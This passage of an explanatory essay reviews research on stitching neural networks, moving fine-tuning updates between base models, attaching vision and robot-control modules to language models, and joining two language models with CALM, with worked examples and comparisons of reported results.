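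In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu showed how far this problem goes. They successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and even did the same with random noise arranged in clusters. This probably works because a classifier only needs to know which group an input belongs to. If each cluster of noise stands for one digit, the map can send the cluster for 7 to the place where the classifier expects pictures of a 7, even though the noise contains nothing about what a 7 looks like.

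Controls can rule out some of these false successes. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires that the map not give the stitched network more capacity than its two parts combined. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that even a linear map can be too flexible when there are few examples. With 1,000 inputs, each represented by a list of 2,560 numbers, a linear map can generally turn any set of lists into any other exactly, even if both are random. Researchers therefore need to test the map on new inputs and check whether noise or an untrained network would do as well as the source.

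A close match at the layer where two networks are joined isn't enough either. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined two large image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2. Training the map between them to imitate DINOv2's representation at that layer left a fairly large error in the final output. Training the map on the final output instead made that error much smaller. Differences that look minor at one layer can evidently have a large effect on later layers.

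Separately trained networks can sometimes work together without training a map between them. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment by Moschella and colleagues, who described each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts. If two networks represent the same texts as similar, they produce nearly the same descriptions. This let the first part of a network trained in one language, such as English, work with the last part of a network trained in another, such as French. The result reduces some of the doubts about joining an English-only model to a Japanese-only one, although the method needs corresponding reference texts in both languages.

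However, researchers usually count stitching as a success when the combined network does about as well as the receiving network did alone. In the experiments with image classifiers, the receiver could already do the task, so it gained no new ability. Testing the forecast's first premise requires a source that can do something the receiver can't, and a map fitted without any examples of that ability.

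## Moving a learned update to a different base model

Developers often replace base models, and an adapter or task vector made for the old model won't work on the new one unless someone converts it. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) describes a common case, in which a company or university keeps a model's architecture but trains new weights on more or better data. Anyone who fine-tuned the old release must then fine-tune the new one. This takes computation, and it may be impossible if the owner had to delete the fine-tuning data because of privacy rules or limited storage.

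Simply adding the old task vector to the new model harms its performance. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, tried this with two image models of the same shape trained on different sets of images. The new model's average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 62.2% to 54.2%, because the two models' weights don't correspond position by position.

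Researchers have therefore looked for ways to convert the update before applying it to the new base. As with merging, recovery can measure how well these methods work. Here, recovery is the moved update's gain as a share of the gain from fine-tuning the new base directly.

Most of the experiments use image models from the CLIP family. Even before fine-tuning, these models can label a picture by comparing it with the category names. The smaller model, ViT-B/16, has about 86 million weights, and the larger, ViT-L/14, has about 300 million. Both are much smaller than current language models. The eight tasks are recognising handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, textures, car models, scenes and two kinds of aerial or satellite picture.

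### Reordering the neurons

The two networks that compute |x| with their neurons in opposite orders become identical if one swaps the neurons of either. The same works in larger networks. If P is a matrix that reorders a list, one can change a layer's weights W and the next layer's weights V as follows:

W′ = PW and V′ = VPᵀ

The first change reorders the layer's outputs, and the second makes the next layer read them in the new order. The network therefore computes exactly what it did before.

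*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2023) lines up two separately trained networks of the same shape by reordering the neurons in one to pair them with the neurons in the other whose weights are most alike. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the method improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. It worked for simpler kinds of network, but a transformer's attention layers consist of several "heads", each of which computes separately with its own block of weights. An ordinary reordering can mix neurons from different heads, which changes what the network computes.

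TransFusion, a method by Rinaldi and colleagues that needs no data, avoids this by pairing whole heads first and then reordering the neurons within each pair. It compares heads by the singular values of their matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. These values stay the same when rows or columns change places, so TransFusion can compare heads before it knows the right order inside them. It then applies the reordering to the task vector and adds the result to the new base.

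TransFusion also recovered only about 5% of the gain from fine-tuning in tests by Son and colleagues. It raised the new model's accuracy from 62.2% to 63.7%, while fine-tuning reached 92.9%. A likely reason is that separately trained networks also distribute features differently among their neurons, and reordering the neurons can't fix that.

### Keeping what the new model's gradient supports

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduced GradFix, which deletes the task vector entries that look harmful and leaves the rest in their original positions, without lining up the networks. It computes the new model's gradient on a few labelled examples, which shows whether raising each weight would increase or reduce the error. GradFix keeps an entry only if it moves its weight in the direction that reduces the error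 for most of the examples.

Suppose the task vector is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (−1, −2, −0.1), which means that raising any of the three weights would reduce the error. GradFix keeps 0.3 and 0.5 and replaces −0.2 with 0. The expected change in the error is

(−1 × 0.3) + (−2 × 0) + (−0.1 × 0.5) = −0.35

This sum cannot be positive, because GradFix removes every entry that would add to it. But the gradient predicts the error well only for small changes, so the update may still harm the model when applied in full.

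On five of the image tasks, with five labelled pictures per category, GradFix recovered 33% of the gain for ViT-B/16 and 40% for ViT-L/14. Fine-tuning the new model briefly on the same pictures recovered 26% and 32%. In a test with T5 language models of about 250 million weights, GradFix recovered 33% with 50 examples per category, while brief fine-tuning gained nothing.

One of the paper's comparisons casts doubt on how much of this came from the old model. Rinaldi and colleagues tested a variant that kept the size of each change in the old task vector but took its direction from the new model's gradient. With one picture per category, it scored 64.2%, compared with 64.5% for GradFix, so the directions the old model had learned seem to add almost nothing. The old update may still help by determining which weights change most, since brief fine-tuning on the same pictures scored only 59.9%.

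### Rotating one model's representations onto the other's

Reordering can only match one neuron with one other, but a rotation can also mix neurons, so it can line up networks that represent the same features with different combinations of neurons. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) uses rotations in a method called THESEUS.

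They run the same sample inputs through both base models and record the representations at each layer. Let X be the table of the old model's representations, with one row per input, and Y the table of the new model's. The method then finds the matrix R that solves

minimise ‖XR − Y‖² over all orthogonal R

where ‖XR − Y‖² is the sum of the squared differences. "Orthogonal" means that R can turn or mirror the representations but can't stretch them. The solution needs no training: a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits XᵀY into three matrices UΣVᵀ, and R = UVᵀ.

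Here is an example in which each representation has two numbers:

| Input | Old model (X) | New model (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |

The best R is a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a) and matches both rows exactly. Now suppose that fine-tuning taught a layer of the old model to add 0.1 times its first input number to its first output number. In the new model, the second number plays the part of the first. The converted update should therefore add 0.1 times the second input number to the second output number. The conversion formula gives exactly that:

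τ_new = R_outᵀ τ_old R_in

where R_in is the rotation for the layer's inputs and R_out the one for its outputs (here, both are the quarter turn). If the new model is wider, R has more columns than rows and fits the old model's representations into part of the larger space.

The ban on stretching has a large effect on accuracy. With 32 sample pictures, THESEUS raised the accuracy of a wider version of ViT-B/16 from 58.8% to 64.6%, while a variant of THESEUS that allowed stretching lowered it to 42.4%. A small sample leaves many directions undetermined, and without the ban the conversion can amplify them enormously.

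THESEUS recovered 18% of the fine-tuning gain in that test, and 34% with 1,600 pictures. Between two models of the same shape, it recovered 47% with 20 pictures per category, slightly more than GradFix's 42%. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the update, scoring 71.2% at full strength while GradFix dropped to 54.5%.

For language, Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates from T5-3B (three billion weights) to T5-Large (about 770 million). On five tests of how two sentences relate, the new model's average score rose from 42.4% to 58.8% when it reused the old model's final classifier. Fine-tuning reached 91.1%, so the transfer recovered 34% of fine-tuning's gain. In summarising news articles, the word-overlap score rose from 0.105 to 0.144, which they report as a 36.5% relative improvement. Fine-tuning reached 0.282, so the transfer recovered only 22% of the gain on this task.

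### Using gradients for the output side

Son and colleagues keep the conversion formula but find R_out in a different way. Their method, BiCo (short for bilinear coordinate alignment), starts from how training produces a task vector. At each step t, simple training changes a layer's weights by a product of two lists, the layer's input x and the gradient g, which shows how the error responds to each output number. The task vector is the sum of these changes:

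τ = −Σ ηₜ gₜᵀ xₜ

where η is the learning rate. One side of the task vector therefore consists of inputs and the other of gradients. BiCo fits R_in to the inputs, as THESEUS does, but fits R_out to the gradients instead of the layer's outputs. This requires labelled examples and one pass forwards and backwards through both base models.

The change made a large difference in a comparison between two ViT-B/16 models, where BiCo scored 79.7% and THESEUS 69.0% with the same 100 pictures. BiCo recovered 43% of the fine-tuning gain with one picture per category and 68% with 20. When the new model was wider, BiCo recovered 54% with 100 pictures. The pictures had to be reasonably varied, since accuracy was 76.5% with a random selection but 66.0% when all 100 came from a single category.

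BiCo can also move an update from ViT-B/16 (12 layers) to ViT-L/14 (24 layers) by using each old layer for about two new ones. The paper reports a gain of 12.9 points, but it mistakenly gives the new model's starting average as 70.3%. The eight scores beside that figure average 73.0%, so the actual gain is 10.2 points, or 47% of the gain from fine-tuning.

Son and colleagues tested only models from related families. They expect that models with substantially different architectures or ways of splitting text into tokens may need a more general method.

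### Rebuilding the update from its effects

THESEUS and BiCo both convert the old task vector. ARIADNE, which Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, builds a new one that has similar effects. It runs sample inputs through the old model before and after fine-tuning and records how the representations changed at each layer. It then rotates these changes into the new model's form, which gives a table D of desired changes, and solves

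minimise ‖H·ΔW − D‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where H is what enters one particular matrix in the matching layer of the new model, ΔW is the change to that matrix, and λ keeps the change small. This also has a direct solution, so it needs no training.

ARIADNE recovered 52% of the fine-tuning gain in a transfer from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, or 61% when it used gradients to find the rotation. It took 53 seconds per task, while THESEUS and BiCo took over half an hour. Rinaldi and colleagues report that ARIADNE also improves language models.

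### How well the results hold up

The later papers also tested the earlier methods, often with much worse results than the original papers had reported. The table shows the share of the fine-tuning gain that each method recovered:

| Tests by | New model | TransFusion | GradFix | THESEUS | BiCo | ARIADNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinaldi and colleagues (THESEUS paper) | Same shape | 4% | 42% | 47% | – | – |
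| Son and colleagues (BiCo paper) | Same shape | 5% | 30% | 29% | 68% | – |
| Rinaldi and colleagues (THESEUS paper) | ViT-L/14 | – | – | 32% | – | – |
| Son and colleagues (BiCo paper) | ViT-L/14 | – | – | 9% | 47% | – |
| Rinaldi and colleagues (ARIADNE paper) | ViT-L/14 | – | – | 8% | 15% | 52% |

Differences in the sample pictures and in how researchers set the update's strength may explain part of this. But the group that had reported 32% for THESEUS found only 8% when it retested the method for the ARIADNE paper. ARIADNE dates from October 2026 and is too new for anyone to have retested it, so its 52% may also turn out to be too high.

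The averages also hide large differences between tasks. ARIADNE raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on handwritten digits from 86.7% to 98.5%, close to the 99.8% from fine-tuning. On a scene-recognition task with 397 categories, accuracy rose only from 73.6% to 73.8%, although fine-tuning reaches 82.6%. This fits the evidence that separate networks agree more on broad categories than on fine detail.

Averaged over the eight image tasks, the old fine-tuned models did better than the new model with the moved updates. In the ARIADNE test, for example, the old ViT-B/16 models averaged 93.2% and the much larger ViT-L/14 averaged 84.5%. ViT-L/14 was slightly better at recognising car models in some tests, but it was already about as good at that before the update. Someone who needs only one task is therefore usually better off with the old model. Moving the update makes sense if they need the task together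 with something the new model does better.

Anyone who keeps the original base model and its fine-tuned version can avoid compounding losses by converting the update directly to each new release. If each move keeps 60% of the gain, the third release then gets 60%, rather than the 22% (0.6³) left after moving the update from one release to the next three times.

Moved updates can also work together. Rinaldi and colleagues used GradFix to move updates for five image tasks into one model. The combined model averaged 66.0%, compared with 65.9% when they moved each update into a separate copy. This is encouraging for adding many updates to one model, although each update lost most of its strength when it was moved.

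### Training the update again

An alternative is to keep the training examples and fine-tune the new base model on them. This recovers the whole gain and works for any model that can process the examples, whatever its architecture.

Son and colleagues estimate that BiCo's passes through the two models take about 12 operations per weight, compared with 32,000 for fine-tuning. This estimate leaves out finding the rotations, which seems to take most of the time in practice. Fine-tuning in these experiments took 2,000 steps of 128 pictures each. For ViT-L/14, that is roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 20 minutes on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. BiCo took 33 minutes in the ARIADNE paper's tests. The hardware may differ, but for models this small, moving an update with BiCo may be no faster than fine-tuning. ARIADNE, which took 53 seconds, would be much faster.

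A moved update can also give fine-tuning a head start. In the THESEUS experiments, a model that started with a moved update performed as well after 50 steps as the plain base model did after 150. That saves 100 steps, or 5% of a 2,000-step run.

If the original examples are gone, a model can generate new ones. *Trans-LoRA* (2024) uses such synthetic data to move LoRA adapters between base models, and between different kinds of adapter, with almost none of the original data. It reports that the new adapters perform as well as or better than the old ones. If that holds widely, retraining on generated data preserves far more than converting weights does, but it takes more computation. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aims to move adapters between different language models without any data.

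The quality of generated examples depends on how well the generator models the task, and *Trans-LoRA* notes a few cases in which the generator didn't model it well enough. The approach probably suits general skills better than private facts. For instance, a generator without access to a company's manuals wouldn't produce the right questions about them. For an adapter that holds such facts, the owner would do better to keep the manuals than to rely on generated examples.

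## Adding senses and movement to a language model

Adding senses is among the cases that best support the forecast, because a language model trained only on text has none and another network can supply them. The usual method connects an image encoder (a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers) to a language model through a small converter called a projector. Researchers have used the same method for sound, video, motion sensors and molecules, and a related method lets a model control a robot.

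### One photograph on its way into a language model

Suppose a photograph of a dog is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, and comes with the question "What is the dog doing?" A typical system processes it in four steps:

1. It cuts the photograph into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 patches.
2. The encoder, usually a transformer trained on pictures, processes the patches together and produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each. Information moves between the patches, so the list for a patch of fur can also indicate that the fur belongs to a dog.
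3. The projector converts each list into one of 4,096 numbers, the length that Llama 3.1 8B uses for a token.
4. The language model takes in the 256 converted lists together with the lists for the question's tokens, and computes an answer in the ordinary way.

The simplest projector is linear. It multiplies each list v by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b:

p = Wv + b

- W has 4,096 × 1,024 = 4,194,304 weights
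- b has 4,096
- together they have about 4.2 million, or 0.05% as many as the language model

Many systems use two layers with a simple non-linear function between them. This takes about 21 million weights if the first layer also outputs 4,096 numbers.

Developers train the projector on pictures with captions. The language model computes a probability for each word of the caption, and training adjusts the projector to raise those probabilities. The error signal passes back through the language model to reach the projector, but the language model's weights can stay frozen. A projector this small can be enough because image networks and language models already sort things into similar broad categories. The converted lists don't have to match any word in the vocabulary, so they can carry details that no single word expresses.

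Using an attached sense also takes extra computation and input space. The encoder has to process every picture, although it is usually much smaller than the language model. Each picture takes up 256 places in the language model's input, and doubling the picture's width and height would raise that to 1,024.

### From Frozen to LLaVA

Four systems from 2021 to 2023 established this design. They differ mainly in which parts their developers left frozen:

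| System | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | Language model | Image encoder and a linear map |
| Flamingo (2022) | Image encoder and language model | A module that condenses the picture, and new layers inside the language model |
| Linear map of Merullo and colleagues (2022) | Image encoder and language model | Linear map |
| LLaVA (2023) | Image encoder | Linear map first, then the map and the language model together |

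Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, built the first of these at DeepMind. They attached a new image encoder to a language model with seven billion weights and trained the encoder on about three million captioned pictures. It turned each picture into only two lists, which took the place of two tokens. Although the training used nothing but captions, the system could also answer questions about photographs, and it did better with a few worked examples in its prompt. On VQAv2, a standard set of such questions, it gave this percentage of correct answers:

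| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5 | 38.2 |
| Language model frozen, all pictures black | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Language model fine-tuned | 24.0 | 29.2 |

The test with black pictures shows how many answers the model could guess from the question alone. With four examples in the prompt, seeing the pictures added only 4.9 points, so most of the score came from the language model. Fine-tuning the language model on the captions gave worse results than leaving it frozen, even when the frozen model was shown only black pictures. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues explain that the captions contained far less data than the model's original training text. Fine-tuning on them evidently damaged general abilities that the questions required.

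Frozen could also combine images with facts learned from text. When the researchers showed it a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, it named the Wright brothers. It can't have learned this from the captions, because the dataset replaces names with general words such as "person". However, the researchers had picked this example from several attempts. On a test of questions that require outside knowledge, the system scored only 12.6% when given four examples, and a version with a much smaller language model (400 million weights) scored 6.6%.

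DeepMind built Flamingo by connecting a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model. One new module condensed the encoder's output into a fixed number of lists of numbers, and new attention layers between the language model's own layers let it use those lists when processing text. These attention layers had no effect at the start of training, so the language model behaved exactly as before. On several benchmarks, Flamingo with a few examples in its prompt outperformed systems fine-tuned on far more data.

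Jack Merullo and colleagues then showed that a single linear map from a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model was enough for the language model to caption images and answer questions about them. Of the encoders they compared, all conveyed visual properties, such as an animal's size, about equally well, but those trained on text as well as pictures were better at conveying categories, such as whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant. A small map therefore works so well partly because popular encoders such as CLIP have already learned from huge numbers of captions. An estimate of the resources needed that counts only the projector omits this earlier training.

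For LLaVA, researchers first trained only a linear map on 595,000 captioned pictures. They then trained the map and the language model together on 158,000 questions, answers and descriptions, which GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions rather than from the pictures themselves. This second stage taught the model to hold a conversation about a picture, but it also changed the language model's weights.

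### How few examples a new sense needs

Hundreds of thousands of captioned photographs are easy to find, but captioned galaxies or molecules are not. İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, tried to manage with as few as 32 examples. Their method, SEMI, adds new kinds of data to Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

1. Train one shared projector on about 694,000 captioned photographs, sounds and videos.
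2. Train a hypernetwork on a further 78,000 examples to write a LoRA adapter for the projector from a small sample of the data.
3. For a new kind of data, have the hypernetwork write an adapter from the available examples, then briefly train the adapted projector on the same examples.

Photographs, sounds and videos are too few kinds of data for a hypernetwork to learn a general rule from. The researchers therefore simulated many more encoders by randomly rotating and reflecting the outputs of the existing ones. This changes the individual numbers but preserves the distances between representations.

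They tested SEMI on satellite images, galaxy images, motion-sensor readings and molecules. They compared it with a new projector trained from scratch, a LoRA adapter trained on the shared projector, and full fine-tuning of the shared projector. The scores measure how closely the model's descriptions match reference descriptions. CIDEr, used for the two kinds of image, and BLEU, used for the others, have different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

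| New data | SEMI, 32 examples | Best alternative, 32 examples | SEMI, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (CIDEr) | 132.8 | 122.5 | 209.8 (about 2,500 examples) |
| Galaxy images (CIDEr) | 220.0 | 94.0 | 349.8 (4,344) |
| Motion sensors (BLEU) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 17.1 (1,670) |
| Molecules (BLEU) | 8.9 | 3.6 | 18.6 (about 26,400) |

(The satellite and galaxy rows use the middle of three encoders.)

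SEMI's advantage was large for galaxies and molecules but small for satellite images and motion sensors. For molecules, SEMI did as well with 32 examples as fine-tuning the shared projector did with 512 and training a new projector did with about 2,000. The advantage disappeared with plenty of data. With 8,192 molecules, fine-tuning the shared projector scored 19.3 and SEMI scored 17.2.

A model can also score well at matching the reference text without perceiving its input accurately. Even with 2,048 examples, SEMI described a form of GABA, a small molecule that carries signals in the brain, as a glycerophospholipid, which is a kind of fat. A language model wrote the galaxy captions from a fixed list of questions about shape, so they repeat the same phrases. Some of SEMI's high score for galaxies may come from learning those phrases.

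Before SEMI could learn a new sense from 32 examples, it had to be trained on about 772,000 examples of other kinds, although that training can be reused for every sense added later. SEMI makes it much easier to connect an existing encoder to a language model, but someone must first train an encoder for each new kind of data. As İnce and colleagues acknowledge, that is possible only if there is enough raw data.

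### What the language model fails to use

An attached encoder can provide information that the language model fails to use. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, with their own encoders on six visual tasks. In one task, the model has to choose which of four points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another. The models often did no better than chance, although their encoders' representations contained the right answer. The models' choices also resembled those they made without the pictures.

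Fu and colleagues could recover the visual information at every layer of the language model about as accurately as from the encoder, so it was not getting lost on the way through. Optimising the prompt helped only a little, which suggests that poor prompts were not the main problem either. They concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

Finding information in a layer doesn't prove that the model could have used it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the parts of a picture that are relevant to the question, then masks the picture so that those parts stand out. This required no training and improved accuracy in models from four families (LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL). Evidently, the models had already located the relevant parts but hadn't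 made full use of them.

Other studies show that the language model also helps process visual information. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that it refines the visual information it receives, and that its best internal representations of a picture compare favourably with those of strong encoders. But some of the visual information inside the language model made perception worse. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the exchange of information between image patches in three models with CLIP encoders, and found that the language model largely made up for the loss.

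These results are compatible if the language model's skill depends on the kind of information. Takishita and colleagues studied the meaning of what a picture shows, which text often describes. People rarely write down which point on one cup corresponds to which point on another, so a language model has had little chance to learn to use that information.

Facts stored in a language model can also become harder to retrieve. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they are built on. In their explanation, a model asked who designed a building in a photograph must first identify the building and then recall the designer, and it may finish the first step too late for the layers that do the recalling. Gemma showed a similar limit with text, where swapping one country for another after layer 21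 no longer changed the answer. A model that identified a country from a picture only after that point might fail to name its capital.

Adding sight can harm a model's handling of text if developers fine-tune the language model, as LLaVA's did, because it can forget some of what it learned earlier. A language model that stays frozen answers questions without pictures exactly as before. Frozen's results show how serious forgetting can be when the new data is narrow, although they come from questions about pictures, not text alone.

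When people read about a scene, they can picture it to help them answer questions about it. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail to use visual representations in this way, but that self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher, can help. The forecast therefore shouldn't assume that a model with both sight and language will automatically use one to improve the other.

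### Training on text and pictures from the start

The alternative to attaching a sense is to train one model on text and pictures together. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare two designs. In "early fusion", a single transformer receives the patches almost directly, after one linear layer. In "late fusion", a separate image encoder processes them first, as in LLaVA. The researchers described the error in predicting held-out data as

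loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the lowest loss that is possible, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. With the best balance of N and D for each amount of compute, the loss of both designs fell in proportion to compute^−0.049. Ten times the compute therefore lowered the loss by about 11% in either case.

Early fusion needed fewer weights, used less memory and trained faster than late fusion, which uses a separate encoder for pictures. After fine-tuning, models with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6% on five sets of questions about pictures with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion. A separate encoder therefore has no inherent advantage, at least in models of this size. The main experiments used small pictures and models with up to about four billion weights, and Shukor and colleagues note that sharper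 pictures would greatly lengthen the input in early fusion.

Both designs in this comparison started from random weights, so it doesn't test attachment. In a further experiment, some models started from DCLM-1B, a language model already trained on more than two trillion tokens of text. Models that started from random weights matched them on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed training, but needed up to a trillion to match them on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures.

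A developer who already has a language model saves up to a trillion tokens of training by starting from it. Someone starting from scratch would need to train the language model on two trillion tokens before adding pictures, so training on text and pictures together could require less overall.

Both approaches are in use. The Qwen-VL and Pixtral models in *A failure of Imagination* started as language models and later gained an image encoder. In 2023, Google described the first Gemini models as trained on several kinds of data from the start.

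If joint training became the norm, fewer senses could be transferred between models. A sense that develops inside one large network can't be removed and added to another, so every developer would have to train it again. Attaching senses separately would then matter mainly for data too rare to include in general training, such as data on molecules or images of galaxies.

Even in joint training, some separation between the senses can be useful. Shukor and colleagues also trained mixtures of experts in which a router could send text and pictures to the same experts. Many experts specialised in one or the other anyway, especially in the first and last layers. These models did better than ones whose experts the researchers had assigned to text or pictures in advance, which suggests that the best arrangement is partly shared.

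### From seeing to moving

Controlling a robot requires a new kind of output. The model gets camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin", and has to produce a rapid series of precise movements.

One way to add movement to a language model is to write movements as tokens, which the model can predict like words. This is slow because the model produces the tokens one after another. π₀-FAST, a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, needed about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. The company's π₀ instead attaches an "action expert", a smaller network that uses the vision-language model's representations through attention. π₀ can issue new movements ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times for π₀-FAST.

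The action expert produces a movement by starting from random numbers and correcting them in a few steps, a method called flow matching. In training, it receives a mixture of the right movement a and random noise ω:

mixture = τa + (1 − τ)ω

where τ is between 0 and 1. It learns to predict the difference ω − a, which shows how to get from the mixture back to the movement. For a single joint with a = 0.8, ω = −0.4 and τ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the difference is −1.2. Subtracting half the difference from the mixture gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the right movement.

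Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied how attaching this module affects the original model. The module starts with random weights, so its early error signals are of little use to the rest of the system. In π₀, these signals also changed the vision-language model's weights and damaged what it had learned. When the researchers told π₀ to put a spoon in the bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

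Freezing the vision-language model, the obvious remedy, led to a success rate of 0%. Driess and colleagues explain that the model had never trained on robot data, so its representations lacked what the action expert needed. Freezing had worked for sight because the projector only had to connect pictures to concepts the language model had already learned. Text and captioned pictures evidently don't teach a model enough about moving an arm.

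Their solution, knowledge insulation, has three parts:

- The vision-language model learns to predict movements as tokens, which gives it representations suitable for control. The robot doesn't use these tokens when it moves.
- The vision-language model continues to train on ordinary pictures and text, so that it forgets less.
- The action expert can use the vision-language model's representations, but its error signals can't change that model's weights.

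The resulting system followed instructions better than π₀ and moved without the delays of π₀-FAST. It also learned faster than π₀, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance on a table-clearing task. Predicting movements in both forms adds about 20% to the compute needed for training. If that increase applies to each step, the new method needs roughly 1.2/7.5, or 16%, of the compute π₀ needs. Continued training on pictures and text was particularly important when the robot had to handle objects not in its training data.

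The evidence is stronger for some parts of the method than for others. In some tests, continued training on pictures and text was enough for good instruction-following, even when the action expert's error signals could still reach the vision-language model. On DROID, a public benchmark with real robot arms, the new system scored 0.55 and π₀ scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09, so the difference may be due to chance. On a simulated test with long tasks, the new system succeeded 85.8% of the time, while a competing system, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 94.5%. The researchers also say its instruction-following is still far from perfect.

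The robots nevertheless show that abilities can accumulate in one system. π₀ started from PaliGemma, which Google had made by joining an image encoder to a language model. Sight and then movement were added to the language model without any of the developers having to start from scratch. But PaliGemma's training changed the language model's weights, and the robot training changed them again, so an adapter made for the original language model might no longer work in the robot's version.

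## Joining two language models through their internal states

In the 2023 discussion of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, participants reduced their disagreement about sharing to a test case. They asked whether someone could turn a language model that knows only English and another that knows only Japanese into an English-to-Japanese translator by training a connection between them with less than 1% of the compute used to train the two models.

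The participant who posed the question weakly expected this to work. Researchers had already connected frozen image encoders to frozen language models with a linear map, so a map that took little training might also be enough to connect the first half of the English model to the second half of the Japanese one. Someone else answered that the models were entirely different and couldn't work together without massive computation and a new model. Another reader thought this claim was too strong, but expected a translator trained from scratch on the same 1% budget to do better than the joined models.

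Most pairs of language models can exchange text, so an internal connection between them is worth building only if it works better than text. The English and Japanese models are an exception, because neither can process the other's output.

### CALM: attention between two frozen models

Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, joined pairs of frozen models from Google's PaLM 2 family with a method called CALM. A large model produces the text while a smaller, specialised model processes the same input alongside it. The connection between them uses attention, which computes a query for the token that needs information, and a key and a value for every token that could supply it. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value gets through. In CALM, the queries come from the large model, and the keys and values come from the small one:

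new representation in the large model = old representation + what its query retrieves from the small model

Before this step, a trained linear map converts the small model's lists of numbers to the length the large model uses. CALM repeats the step for every fourth layer of the small model. Both models must process each new token, so the joined system takes more computation to run than the large model alone.

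In the cleanest experiment, the small model had memorised 25,000 made-up codes, each standing for a number. The large model could do arithmetic but had never seen the codes. Bansal and colleagues trained the connection on examples that covered only 20% of the codes, then tested it on arithmetic with the rest:

| Task | Small model | Large model | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing codes with their numbers | 98.1% | 0% | 92.9% |
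| Arithmetic with numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Arithmetic with codes | 0.7% | 0% | 84.3% |

One of the sceptics in 2023 doubted that two transformers could easily share knowledge if each had learned a fact that the other lacked. The two models here did share knowledge, even for codes that weren't used to train the connection. But text would have worked fairly well too. If the small model wrote out the numbers and the large one did the sum, they would be right about 0.981 × 0.737 = 72% of the time, with no connection to train. The joined system also did better on codes than the large model did on plain numbers, so training the connection presumably taught the system some arithmetic.

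For more realistic tests, Bansal and colleagues used small models that had trained further on text in about 1,000 languages or on program code. They trained the connections on about 5% of the language data and 7% of the code data. The last column shows the large model after further training on all of the data:

| Test | Small model | Large model | Joined | Large model, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
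| Translating ten languages into English (text overlap) | 37.2 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 48.2 |
| School mathematics in ten little-used languages (%) | 5.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Completing code (%) | 19.5 | 16.4 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| Writing code from a description (%) | 28.0 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| Explaining code (text overlap) | 29.6 | 32.3 | 32.8 | 29.0 |

The joined system beat both of its parts in every comparison. Further training of the large model gave better results for translation and for writing code, but made the model forget some of what it had learned. On mathematics in widely used languages, the further-trained model scored 27.1% and the joined system 33.1%. The paper's summary claims a 40% relative improvement for generating and explaining code, on a par with full fine-tuning. The claim is roughly true only for code completion, which improved by 37%. Writing code from a description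 improved by 13%, far less than with further training, and explanations hardly improved.

Some of the gain also did not come from the small model's knowledge. When the researchers replaced the small model with an untrained network of the same kind, the system still scored 20.1% on code completion, about 60% of the way from 16.4% to 22.5%. The extra trainable weights and the training examples must account for that part. Translation depended much more on the small model's knowledge. The joined system beat the large model in 175 of 192 languages, but in only 43 with the untrained network. A LoRA adapter of the same size, trained on the same examples, improved translation in 82 languages.

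### NinaXander: half a transformer and half a recurrent network

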